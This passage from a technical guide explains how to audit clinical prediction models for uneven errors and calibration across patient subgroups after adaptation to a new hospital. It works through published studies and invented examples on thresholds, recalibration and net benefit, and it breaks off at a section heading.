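Some groups will remain too small even if the auditor labels every member. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends recording such a group as unresolved, then collecting more data or pooling it with related groups. Pooling with another hospital's patients brings in the effects of that hospital's scanners and labelling habits, and pooling with a broader group can hide the difference the auditor is looking for. When neither kind of pooling is acceptable, the auditor is left with evidence about which inputs the model uses, how the adaptation method treats rare cases, and what doctors have noticed about the model's mistakes in those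 patients.

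## Comparing errors in each subgroup before and after adaptation

An auditor who has labelled target patients from each subgroup can run the model on them before and after adaptation and compare the errors in each subgroup. The auditor should count errors at the threshold the hospital will use to make decisions, because subgroups with the same AUROC can have very different error rates at that threshold.

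*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a model with one shared threshold over-diagnoses some groups (high sensitivity, many false alarms) and under-diagnoses others (low sensitivity, few false alarms). In the X-ray studies it cites, AUROC was often similar for Black and White patients, but the models missed more disease in Black patients and raised more false alarms in White patients.

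Suppose a model separates ill from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.84 in both group A and group B, but scores everyone in group B half a standard deviation lower. A threshold with 76% sensitivity and specificity in group A then has 58% sensitivity and 88% specificity in group B.

The gap can also change with little change in AUROC. In an experiment on 3,300 retinal maps, Kurian and colleagues added a training penalty aimed at the groups with the worst errors. Their index of disparity in error rates, which is zero when all groups have equal rates, fell from 0.35 to 0.23, while AUROC fell by only 0.006.

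Adaptation often comes with a new threshold, and the auditor should measure the effects of the two changes separately. In the Portsmouth COVID-19 results, the new threshold alone produced nearly all of the gain in sensitivity, so it is worth testing the unadapted model with a new threshold as a third version. Published gaps may not match what patients would experience, because researchers often choose the threshold that maximises a statistic such as the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

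### A before-and-after table

Take the 100 ill patients of the earlier paired example as group B, and add 400 ill patients from group A.

| | Ill patients | Caught before | Caught after | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 320 (80%) | 332 (83%) | 8 | 20 |
| Group B | 100 | 80 (80%) | 72 (72%) | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 500 | 400 (80%) | 404 (80.8%) | 18 | 22 |

Overall sensitivity rises slightly, and a gap of 11 points opens where there was none. The standard error of the change within a group of n ill patients, with m newly missed and c newly caught, is

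√(m + c − (m − c)²/n) / n

This gives 1.3 points for group A, 3.4 for group B, and 3.6 for the difference between the two changes. The 95% interval for the growth in the gap therefore runs from about 4 to 18 points. The interval for the new gap is wider, about 1 to 21 points, because it also reflects which patients happened to be in each group.

The auditor needs the same table for healthy patients. A method that simply flags more people will raise sensitivity in every group, and the extra false alarms will appear only in the second table.

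### Splitting a target gap into its parts

The table starts at the target, but some of a gap may have existed at the source. Yang and colleagues, in the 2024 chest X-ray study that supplied the prevalence tests, split a target gap like this:

gap at target = gap at source + (change in group 1 − change in group 2)

For any measure, each group's change is its value at the target minus its value at the source.

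Their example is a model that decides whether an X-ray is free of disease, trained on images from Stanford and tested on images from Boston. The error that matters most is false reassurance, where the model calls an ill patient healthy. At Stanford, the rates for women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so a developer working only on that gap would have had nothing to fix. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women. False reassurance had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and this uneven increase accounts for almost the whole gap.

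The same subtraction can be repeated for adaptation:

gap after adaptation = gap at source + uneven effect of the move + uneven effect of adaptation

| Sensitivity | Source | Target, unadapted | Target, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 85% | 75% | 84% |
| Group B | 83% | 65% | 70% |
| Gap | 2 points | 10 points | 14 points |

In this invented case, the move added eight points to the gap, and adaptation added four because it helped both groups but helped group A more. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would attribute all 12 points to adaptation.

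The first step is harder to interpret than the second because the source and target columns usually describe different people. The effect of the move therefore reflects changes in both equipment and patients.

### The same patients, imaged two ways

*FairDomain* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by using retinal images of the same patients, from a Harvard eye hospital, for both source and target. The source images come from optical coherence tomography, a scan that specialist clinics use routinely, and the target images come from a scanning laser. Any change in a gap must therefore come from the imaging or the adaptation.

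One task was to detect glaucoma, with 8,000 patients for training and 2,000 for testing. The team tried two unsupervised methods, CGDM and CDTrans.

| AUROC for glaucoma | All patients | White | Black | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images, unadapted | 0.803 | 0.815 | 0.730 | 0.085 |
| Target images, unadapted | 0.537 | 0.524 | 0.511 | 0.013 |
| Target images, CGDM | 0.618 | 0.671 | 0.604 | 0.067 |
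| Target images, CDTrans | 0.633 | 0.628 | 0.614 | 0.014 |

CGDM raised AUROC by 0.147 for White patients and 0.093 for Black patients, so the gap between them grew by 0.054. CDTrans raised it by almost the same amount in both groups (0.104 and 0.103), but its gains were less even by ethnicity. It widened the gap between non-Hispanic and Hispanic patients from 0.038 to 0.056, and CGDM widened it to 0.066.

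The smaller gap in the second row is not evidence of fairness, because an AUROC of 0.537 is close to guessing, and a model that guesses is equally useless for everyone. Some of the widening under CGDM is expected as the model regains its skill, and the gap is still smaller than on the source images. None of the adapted models is good enough for clinical use.

The results also lack confidence intervals. If the test set has the same racial mix as the whole collection, it includes about 290 Black patients. Assuming that half of each group has glaucoma, the margin of error on each White–Black gap under adaptation is roughly 0.07. The true gap for CGDM, measured at 0.067, could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.14, so the results don't firmly establish that CGDM performs differently for the two groups. The study doesn't report sensitivity or specificity at a threshold either.

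Tian and colleagues summarise accuracy and fairness in one equity-scaled score:

equity-scaled AUROC = overall AUROC / (1 + sum over groups of |overall AUROC − group AUROC|)

With the Asian patients included, the sum of differences nearly doubled under CGDM, from 0.057 to 0.111. The score still improved, from 0.508 to 0.556, because overall AUROC rose by 15% and the denominator by only 5%. The score also drops as much when a group does better than the average as when it does worse by the same amount. An auditor can report such a score, but it can't replace the separate results for each group.

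The CGDM results in the table are worth checking because the overall AUROC is oddly lower than both the AUROC for White patients, who make up 77% of the data, and the 0.662 for Asian patients. Pooled AUROC also compares patients across groups, so the model must have ranked those pairs poorly. The same score probably meant different things in different groups.

The second task was to outline the cup, a hollow in the centre of the optic nerve head, and the rim of tissue around it. Doctors judge glaucoma partly from the size of the cup relative to the whole nerve head. The DAFormer method raised the Dice score (a measure of overlap with the reference outline, where 1 is perfect) from 0.700 to 0.804 for the cup, but lowered it from 0.495 to 0.332 for the rim.

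| Dice score for the rim | White | Black | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.499 | 0.472 | 0.027 |
| DAFormer | 0.329 | 0.345 | −0.016 |

The rim gap shrank and slightly reversed because the outlines got much worse for everyone. An audit that tracked only the size of the gap would have counted this as progress. Two other methods, PixMatch and CBST, improved both the cup and the rim, so the choice of method caused the damage. DAFormer's overall rim score also differs between the analyses by race (0.332), gender (0.345) and ethnicity (0.418). If these are separate training runs, the variation between runs is larger than most of the gaps between groups.

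### Uneven benefits in other kinds of data

The direction of the change also varies outside imaging. *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions* examined models that forecast blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes and found that predictions were slightly more accurate for White than for Black participants. The gap grew with the share of White people in the training data and disappeared after transfer learning, though the original difference may have been too small to matter clinically.

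*Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* compares heart-attack models with and without pre-training on other electrocardiogram tasks. Pre-training generally helped women more than men and younger patients more than older ones. The best model did somewhat worse for women than for men without pre-training and slightly better for women with it. One larger model lost a little accuracy in patients over 74 when pre-trained. Because the baseline models were trained from scratch, these results show who benefits from pre-training, which is slightly different from who benefits when a hospital adapts a working model.

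Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared unadapted and adapted models on the same target cases in *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations*. They moved a model that predicts emergency visits and hospital stays from Washington State to Virginia, among people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The unadapted model had an AUROC of 0.725 and the best of the adapted models had 0.728, a difference well within chance. But the largest difference in error rates between racial groups was 0.897 for the unadapted model and 0.541 for the adapted one.

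That would be a case of equal averages hiding unequal errors, but the subgroup figures may be unreliable. The test set included only 53 Native Americans. For another adapted model, the paper reports a largest racial difference in sensitivity of 0.155 and a sensitivity of zero among Native Americans, so no racial group in that analysis could have a sensitivity above 15.5%. Yet the same model's overall sensitivity is 59.8%. Overall sensitivity can't exceed that of the best group, so the two results must come from different thresholds or contain an error. Auditors can quickly check their own tables for the same inconsistency.

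### Fairness at the source does not predict fairness at the target

A developer without target labels might hope that a model with small gaps between subgroups at the source will also have small gaps elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested this by training 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from Boston and evaluating them, without adaptation, on five collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training algorithms, with 12 settings for each algorithm and three repeats.

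In all 16 combinations of task and grouping, models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but the gaps between groups did not carry over reliably. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98, so the fairest models stayed the fairest. For detecting collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

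This matters for adapted models because developers often tune them on source labels. In about half of these combinations, choosing the candidate with the smallest source gap would have helped little or done harm at a new site. Differences in prevalence and age do not fully explain the gaps. When the team rebalanced a test set so that disease and demographic groups had equal proportions, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

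Yang and colleagues also tested choosing models by how little their features revealed about a patient's group. They measured this by freezing each network and training a simple classifier to predict the group from its features. On the source data, models whose features revealed more about age, race or sex had larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five examples reported. Across 42 combinations of new data set, task and grouping, the models whose features revealed least had smaller gaps on average than those chosen for a small source gap. Adversarial training that removes group information performed best on average among the six algorithms. It works like the site-alignment method described earlier, but with a classifier that predicts the group.

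The size of this advantage is less certain than a reader might conclude from the p-values. One is below 10⁻⁹⁰, but it comes from a test comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 results, and drawing more resamples would make it smaller without adding any data. The team also cautions that a model may encode a patient's group without using it, and that sex or age can be a real cause of disease.

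### The dispute over demographic information

Gupta and colleagues' results challenge the finding that hiding demographics helps at new sites. In their X-ray model, built on a pretrained network called Rad-DINO, the layers that encoded race most weakly had the largest gaps between subgroups. Overall accuracy did not predict these gaps either. Four versions of the most elaborate adaptation method, each using different layers, had nearly the same AUROC for consolidation (filled air spaces in the lung), between 0.826 and 0.831, but their subgroup results differed noticeably.

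This evidence against hiding demographics is weaker than it first seems. A classifier could identify Black patients with an AUROC of 0.88 even from the early layers, and 0.95 from the late layers, so the study compared strong encoding of race with very strong encoding. The study also used only one data set and measured gaps in AUROC, whereas Yang and colleagues measured error rates at new sites.

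*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that people often confuse. One is to give the features the same distribution in every group. The model then flags the same share of each group, which puts the same lower bound on its errors as aligning two sites does. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the images are.

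The other aim is to match the distribution of features across groups separately for ill and healthy patients. The model can then flag different shares of each group while sensitivity and specificity stay equal across groups. But if ill patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, matching the features removes that difference, and the same features no longer indicate the same severity in both groups.

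Parikh and colleagues tested both aims on X-rays after removing half of the positive cases among women, which made prevalence unequal. The results for edema (fluid in the lungs) were:

| | Ordinary training | Same features in both sexes | Same features among the ill and among the healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for identifying sex | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| AUROC for edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
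| Gap in error rates | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Removing information about sex narrowed the gap in error rates with almost no loss in AUROC, as Yang and colleagues would expect. But it also roughly doubled the gap in positive predictive value and worsened calibration by group, which a developer who reported only error rates would miss.

On data sets without images, the first aim usually failed on error rates as well. The gap grew in four of five, and in the one called Dutch it rose from 0.05 to 0.31 while AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The group could barely be predicted from the Dutch features (an AUROC of 0.52), whereas sex could still be predicted to some extent from the X-ray features. Parikh and colleagues therefore suggest that earlier benefits came from incomplete removal. That is plausible, but the groups in the Dutch data also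 differed more to begin with. The ordinary model's flag rates for the two groups differed by 30 percentage points, compared with 15 for edema, so the bound was more restrictive for Dutch.

Other results fit this reading. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes a method that separates disease features from demographic ones without discarding either. The gap in error rates across combined demographic groups was 10.9% with the full method and 17.7% without the component that keeps the two sets of features uncorrelated. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that removing demographic information has fundamental limits when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Data from a new hospital do not meet that condition, so the proof does not rule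 out a benefit there.

Together, the studies support reducing demographic information that the diagnosis doesn't need, but give little support for removing all demographic information. Strong encoding of this information gives an auditor reason to look closely at a model's errors. If two candidate models are otherwise equal and no target labels exist, the one that encodes less of it may be the better choice.

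### Why unequal performance is not proof of unfairness

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups, because the groups' patients differ. We have so far treated a gap as a sign that something is wrong, but a gap alone doesn't prove it.

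Suppose a blood test is the only input, and a low, middle or high result means a 5%, 40% or 90% risk of illness in both groups. The model gives every patient the correct risk and flags those above 50%, so it flags only patients with high results.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low result (ill) | 700 (35) | 500 (25) |
| Middle result (ill) | 100 (40) | 400 (160) |
| High result (ill) | 200 (180) | 100 (90) |
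| All ill people | 255 | 275 |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 33% |

The gap is 38 points because Group B has more people whose result is ambiguous. They may deserve a better test or a lower threshold, but retraining the model on the same input would not help, since no model that uses only this test could predict anyone's risk better.

Pfohl and colleagues test whether such a difference explains a gap with a controlled evaluation. They weight the whole population so that some variable has the same distribution as in the subgroup, then compare the weighted result with the subgroup's own. In this example, if we weight group A's patients to match group B's mix of test results, group A's sensitivity falls to 33% and no gap remains.

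The right variable to control for depends on how the groups differ. If only the inputs differ, as in this example, controlling for the inputs removes the gap. If only prevalence differs, controlling for the diagnosis removes it, provided that the model doesn't use group membership. If the disease looks different in the two groups, neither works, and a gap can persist even with the best possible model. Controlling for the predicted risk instead tests calibration, which is whether a given predicted risk means the same in each group.

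A controlled evaluation can also hide a model's error. Suppose the threshold in the example is 30%. A correct model would then flag middle results as well, and would catch 86% of ill people in group A and 91% in group B. A faulty model that gives everyone with a middle result a 5% risk would catch 71% and 33% instead. Weighting by test result would again remove the gap, although here the gap comes from a fixable error. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise using controlled evaluations together with the ordinary comparison.

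In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a model to predict which surgical patients would keep using opioids. Its AUROC was unexpectedly higher for Black patients (0.93), who made up 5% of the data, than for White patients (0.86). Black patients varied more in pain, other illnesses and predicted risk, which made them easier to rank by risk. When the researchers matched each Black patient with one or two similar White patients, AUROC among the matched White patients was 0.88 or 0.89, and the difference was no longer significant.

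Matching also reduced the number of White patients, which alone makes significance harder to reach. The drop in the difference, from 0.066 to about 0.04 or 0.05, is better evidence, and it means the measured characteristics explain perhaps a third to a half of the difference. Specificity was lower in Black patients despite their higher AUROC, so a hospital reassured by the 0.93 would have overlooked the extra false alarms.

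Equal measured performance doesn't prove fairness either. Suppose group B has 100 ill people and the model flags 60 of them, so its true sensitivity is 60%. Doctors test few of the people in this group whose illness is hard to recognise, so they diagnose only 70 of the 100. The model flagged 58 of those 70, which gives a measured sensitivity of 83%. If measured sensitivity in group A is also 83%, the audit will report no gap. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection into the data depends on both the outcome and the group, no test on the selected data alone can reliably detect the problem, so the auditor has to know how patients came to be labelled.

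### What to conclude from a gap

These objections apply mainly to comparisons between groups, and much less to comparisons of two models on the same patients. If sensitivity in group B falls from 80% to 72% after adaptation, harder cases cannot explain the drop, because the patients and their labels are the same. Such a drop is therefore the most direct evidence that adaptation did harm, while a gap between groups is a reason to investigate.

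| Result on the same target patients | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| One group has more errors after adaptation | Adaptation harmed that group | Whether its labels are reliable, and whether a new threshold alone causes the loss |
| Every group improves, but the gap widens | Uneven benefit | Whether another candidate helps the lagging group more |
| The gap narrows, but every group gets worse | Adaptation failed | Whether the unadapted model or another method is better |
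| The gap is about the same before and after | The cause lies outside adaptation | Patient mix, disease type, labelling and the gap at the source |

Labels can make even a paired comparison misleading. A model can appear to improve because it has learned a stricter labelling rule, as in the hip example, or appear to get worse for a group because that group's labels are poor.

The auditor should also express the change as a number of patients. A drop of eight percentage points in sensitivity means 16 more missed diagnoses per 1,000 people if 20% of the group are ill, and fewer than one if 1% are. How much this matters depends on the harm a missed diagnosis does to the patient, which clinicians and people in that group should judge.

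## Checking calibration and the decision threshold in each subgroup

A decision threshold has a clear meaning only if the predicted risks are accurate. If a hospital acts at a predicted risk of 10%, but patients in one group with that prediction have a true risk of 20%, staff are unknowingly requiring a higher risk before they act for that group. Auditors therefore check calibration in each subgroup before and after adaptation, and then check whether the threshold is still appropriate.

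### What the calibration measures capture

The simplest check is to divide the number of people who are ill by the sum of everyone's predicted risks. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues found a ratio of 1.23 when they tested their ovarian tumour model on 894 women, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

The calibration intercept a and slope b come from the recalibration formula, fitted to labelled cases as a measurement and not as a correction:

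log-odds(observed risk) = a + b × log-odds(predicted risk)

Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk. A slope below 1 means its predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. Some statisticians hold b at 1 when estimating a, so that a reflects only the average error. Others fit both at once, and a is then the observed log-odds among patients with a predicted risk of 50%. An audit should state which method it uses.

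A model's predictions can be accurate on average but wrong for people at high or low risk. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* describes two ways of adjusting an American heart-risk equation to a Chinese population. With the first, average predicted and observed risks agreed to within about 4% in both sexes, but the calibration slopes were 0.63 in women and 0.66 in men, so predictions were too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. The second method brought the slopes to 0.94 in women and 1.01 in men.

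A calibration curve plots the observed rate against the predicted risk. It can show, for example, that predicted risks are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a good curve. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 ill and 200 healthy people to draw a curve, which means labelling about 4,000 people in a subgroup with 5% prevalence. For smaller groups, they consider reporting only the intercept and slope defensible. They advise against the common Hosmer–Lemeshow test because its p-value gives neither the direction nor the size of the error.

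Expected calibration error, which the blood-cell study used, summarises the curve in one number. The auditor sorts patients into bands of predicted risk and calculates

ECE = sum over bands of (share of patients in the band) × |average predicted risk − observed rate|

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk, and it changes with the choice of risk bands. It also makes small groups look worse. If 100 patients are split into ten bands of ten, and everyone's predicted and true risk is 20%, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.10. A larger group with equally good predictions would score much closer to zero. The integrated calibration index avoids bands by averaging the distance between a smoothed calibration curve and perfect calibration, but it depends on how the curve is smoothed.

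The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy:

Brier = average of (predicted risk − outcome)²

The Brier score for the 1,000 patients in the four-row table near the start is 0.075. A model that gave all of them the average risk of 10% would score 0.09. The score reflects both ranking and calibration, so an improvement could come from either or both. It also depends on prevalence: if half the patients were ill, a model that gave everyone the correct average risk would score 0.25. Auditors can use the score to compare two versions of a model on the same group, but not to compare groups.

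### How errors in two groups cancel

A model might predict a 20% risk for every patient when the true rate is 18% in group A, which has four fifths of the patients, and 28% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Predicted risk | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Observed rate | 18% | 28% | 20% |
| Observed / predicted | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.13 | +0.44 | 0 |
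| Expected calibration error | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the last column the model looks perfect. The pooled Brier score would hardly raise suspicion either, because it is 0.160 and giving each group its own true rate would lower it only to 0.158. But if the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk of at least 25%, it will treat nobody in group B, whose true risk is 28%. Among 10,000 patients, that leaves 560 ill people in group B untreated. A model that gives patients different risks can have the same problem at every level of risk while its pooled calibration curve still lies on the diagonal.

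Good overall calibration may have hidden a subgroup error in the heart-risk model for people who use stimulants that Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*. Across 6,940 patients, the predicted rate of heart disease and stroke was 30.1% and the observed rate was 29.6%. Among the 261 who used both drugs, there were 21% more events than predicted. The interval around that figure includes zero error, but the model's design could plausibly produce such an error. The model has a single yes-or-no predictor for using only cocaine, so it treats people who use both drugs like the 1,075 who use only methamphetamine, and errors in the two groups can offset each other.

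The ratio was 1.00 for Black patients, women and men, but this is less reassuring than it looks because a standard logistic regression makes average predicted and observed risks equal, on the data used to fit it, in any group that has its own yes-or-no predictor. This model included such predictors for sex and Black race, and Harris and colleagues calculated the subgroup results on the fitting data.

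### A malnutrition model in use at five hospitals

Five hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai health system have used a model called MUST-Plus since 2020 to predict moderate or severe malnutrition from 53 items in the health record. Dietitians use the predictions to decide which patients to see first. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) compared its predictions with the dietitians' diagnoses in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*. They recalibrated the model on 49,652 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022, then tested it on 17,278 patients from the first nine months of 2023, of whom 4,005 (23%) were malnourished.

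The "average error" below is the integrated calibration index.

| | Intercept before | Slope before | Average error before | Intercept after | Slope after | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.17 | 1.37 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Black | −1.07 | 1.43 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| White | −1.17 | 1.29 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Women | −1.49 | 1.42 | 0.24 | −0.11 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
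| Men | −0.88 | 1.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The original model greatly overestimated risk in every group. Its AUROC of 0.81 gave no hint of this. (The methods section of the article gives the sign of the intercept the wrong way round, but the discussion interprets it correctly.)

The intercepts and slopes are easier to judge when converted to risks. When the original model predicted 50%, about 18% of women and 29% of men were malnourished. The difference by race was smaller, at 26% for Black and 24% for White patients. It grew at higher risks. When the model predicted 80%, about 71% of Black and 65% of White patients were malnourished. Each group had thousands of patients, so even small differences reach statistical significance.

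Part of the overestimation may come from the study's design. Liou and colleagues used each patient's highest prediction during the stay, which tends to be too high. They also included only patients a dietitian had assessed. Since the model's predictions influenced which patients dietitians saw, malnourished patients with low predictions are probably underrepresented, and the model's true sensitivity may be lower than the study found.

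After recalibration, the difference between women and men almost disappeared. A single correction for everyone could not have done this, because a woman and a man with the same predicted risk before recalibration would also have the same predicted risk after it. For example, a risk of 50% would become about 24% for both, which is still too high for the woman and too low for the man. Liou and colleagues therefore seem to have recalibrated each group separately, although they do not say so outright.

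Recalibration does not always help every group. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* reports that recalibrating an American heart-risk equation brought its average predictions closer to observed rates in every combination of sex and race except White women, whose risk the original equation had overestimated least.

### Better calibrated, with more patients missed

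Recalibration also changed which patients the malnutrition model flagged. The last two rows apply the reported rates to the 17,278 patients from 2023.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Specificity | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Malnourished patients missed | about 1,000 | about 2,600 |
| Other patients flagged | about 3,450 | about 930 |

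Recalibration raised accuracy by six percentage points, but the model missed about 1,600 more malnourished patients. A rule that flagged nobody would have had an accuracy of 0.77, higher than the original model's and only slightly lower than the recalibrated model's.

Sensitivity fell furthest in women, to 0.27. The article's sentence reporting this also gives women a sensitivity of 0.95, which is probably their specificity, since a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.27 would give an accuracy of about 0.81, close to the 0.82 reported.

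The threshold probably caused the missed cases. Logistic recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order of risk, so a threshold adjusted to match the new risks could flag exactly the same people. The five hospitals had used thresholds between 0.44 and 0.58. Liou and colleagues do not state in the main text which threshold they applied after recalibration, but the results are what we would expect if it stayed near 0.5.

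To move a threshold, the auditor puts it through the same formula as the risks. With the overall intercept and slope, an old threshold of 0.50 becomes

log-odds(new threshold) = −1.17 + 1.37 × 0 = −1.17

which is a risk of about 24%. The range of 0.44 to 0.58 becomes about 18% to 33%. Leaving the threshold at 0.50 after recalibration has the same effect as raising the old one to about 0.70. With separate recalibrations it is like raising it to 0.65 for men and 0.74 for women, which would explain why women lost more sensitivity. Liou and colleagues expect a lower threshold to improve sensitivity and leave it to future work.

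Whether to move the threshold depends on how it was chosen. The Mount Sinai hospitals had chosen 0.50 because it balanced sensitivity and specificity well on the old scores. It had no meaning apart from those scores, so there was no reason to keep it. The 10% threshold for ovarian tumours represents a real risk at which surgeons would choose the more extensive operation, so it should stay at 10% after recalibration, but which patients fall above it should change.

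When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ovarian model, which had underestimated risk, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Accuracy got worse even though the predicted risks improved. At Mount Sinai, accuracy improved but the model missed far more patients. Accuracy was not a useful guide to whether recalibration had helped in either case, because it gives false positives and false negatives equal weight.

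When the decision threshold is fixed, poor calibration can also lead to overtreatment. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues compares two British heart-risk models with nearly the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other selected 206 because it overestimated risk.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of each error

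For a patient with risk p, acting brings a benefit with probability p and does needless harm with probability 1 − p. Acting is worthwhile when p × benefit is greater than (1 − p) × harm, so the threshold is

t = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here "benefit" is what an ill person gains from being flagged instead of missed, and "harm" is what a healthy person loses from being flagged. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a cancer for which missing the diagnosis is four times as bad as doing an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

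The formula also gives the trade-off implied by an existing threshold. When the predicted risks are correct, a 50% threshold implies that missing a malnourished patient is no worse than sending a dietitian to someone who didn't need one, and few hospitals would agree with that. Before recalibration, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a real risk of 18% in women and 29% in men. Although nobody had decided to treat the sexes differently, the hospitals were accepting, at the margin, about 4.4 needless visits to find one malnourished woman and 2.4 to find one malnourished man.

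Clinicians and patients will not agree on one exact ratio. In the ovarian example, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds between 5% and 40%. An auditor can test the model across that whole range.

### Comparing the options by net benefit

Net benefit puts both errors on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

For a decision threshold t, the fraction t / (1 − t) is the harm of one unnecessary intervention relative to the benefit of one correct intervention. At a threshold of 20% it is 0.25, so the harm of four false alarms equals the benefit of finding one ill person. The auditor compares the model with the policies of flagging everyone and flagging nobody.

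These are the results for the malnutrition model, per 1,000 patients, calculated from the published rates:

| Policy | Malnourished and flagged | Others flagged | Net benefit if a miss is 4 times as bad | Net benefit if both errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and thresholds | 174 | 200 | 124 | −26 |
| Recalibrated model as reported | 81 | 54 | 68 | 27 |
| Flag everyone | 232 | 768 | 40 | −536 |
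| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless visit, recalibration nearly halves the net benefit. The original and recalibrated versions have equal net benefit when a missed case is about 1.6 times as bad. The table leaves out the best option, which is to recalibrate and also set the threshold at 20%. If the new risks are right, that should do at least as well as the original flags, because the auditor would act on exactly the patients whose expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.

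A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading its horizontal axis as preference, or how much someone minds a missed case compared with an unnecessary intervention. If one policy has the highest net benefit across all reasonable preferences, the hospital doesn't have to choose a single ratio.

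Net benefit depends mostly on calibration near the threshold. Errors elsewhere, such as predicting 70% for patients whose risk is 85%, don't change anyone's treatment. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* considers techniques that prioritize the region around the threshold. In its American heart-risk example, with a treatment threshold of 7.5%, ordinary logistic recalibration already came close to the highest achievable net benefit.

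Ordinary net benefit is a poor way to compare groups. Its maximum is the group's prevalence, and a policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, although it does more damage where the disease is common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, restore the term that the usual formula drops:

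subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents. A group in which no one has the disease scores 1, and a group in which everyone has it and is untreated scores 0.

They tested models for referring people to a diabetes prevention programme, using data on 477,558 people in the UK, a threshold of 15% and a λ of 0.58. Without any programme, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 in the white group and 9,380 in the Asian group. A model that used ethnicity narrowed the gap by raising these scores to 9,808 and 9,435. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group and raised its score by only about 23 points instead of 55, so leaving ethnicity out for the sake of fairness would lose more than half of that group's benefit.

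If there is enough capacity to treat everyone above the threshold, improving the result in one group doesn't harm the others, but limited capacity forces a trade-off between groups. In a second example, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues considered lung cancer screening in which only 3% of people could be scanned, and varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Among the best available compromises, the overall score differed by at most 0.8 per 10,000, while the score of the most deprived fifth differed by 4.2. A hospital could therefore do noticeably more for that group with only a small reduction in the overall score. The result assumes that screening prevents the same share of deaths in every group.

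### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

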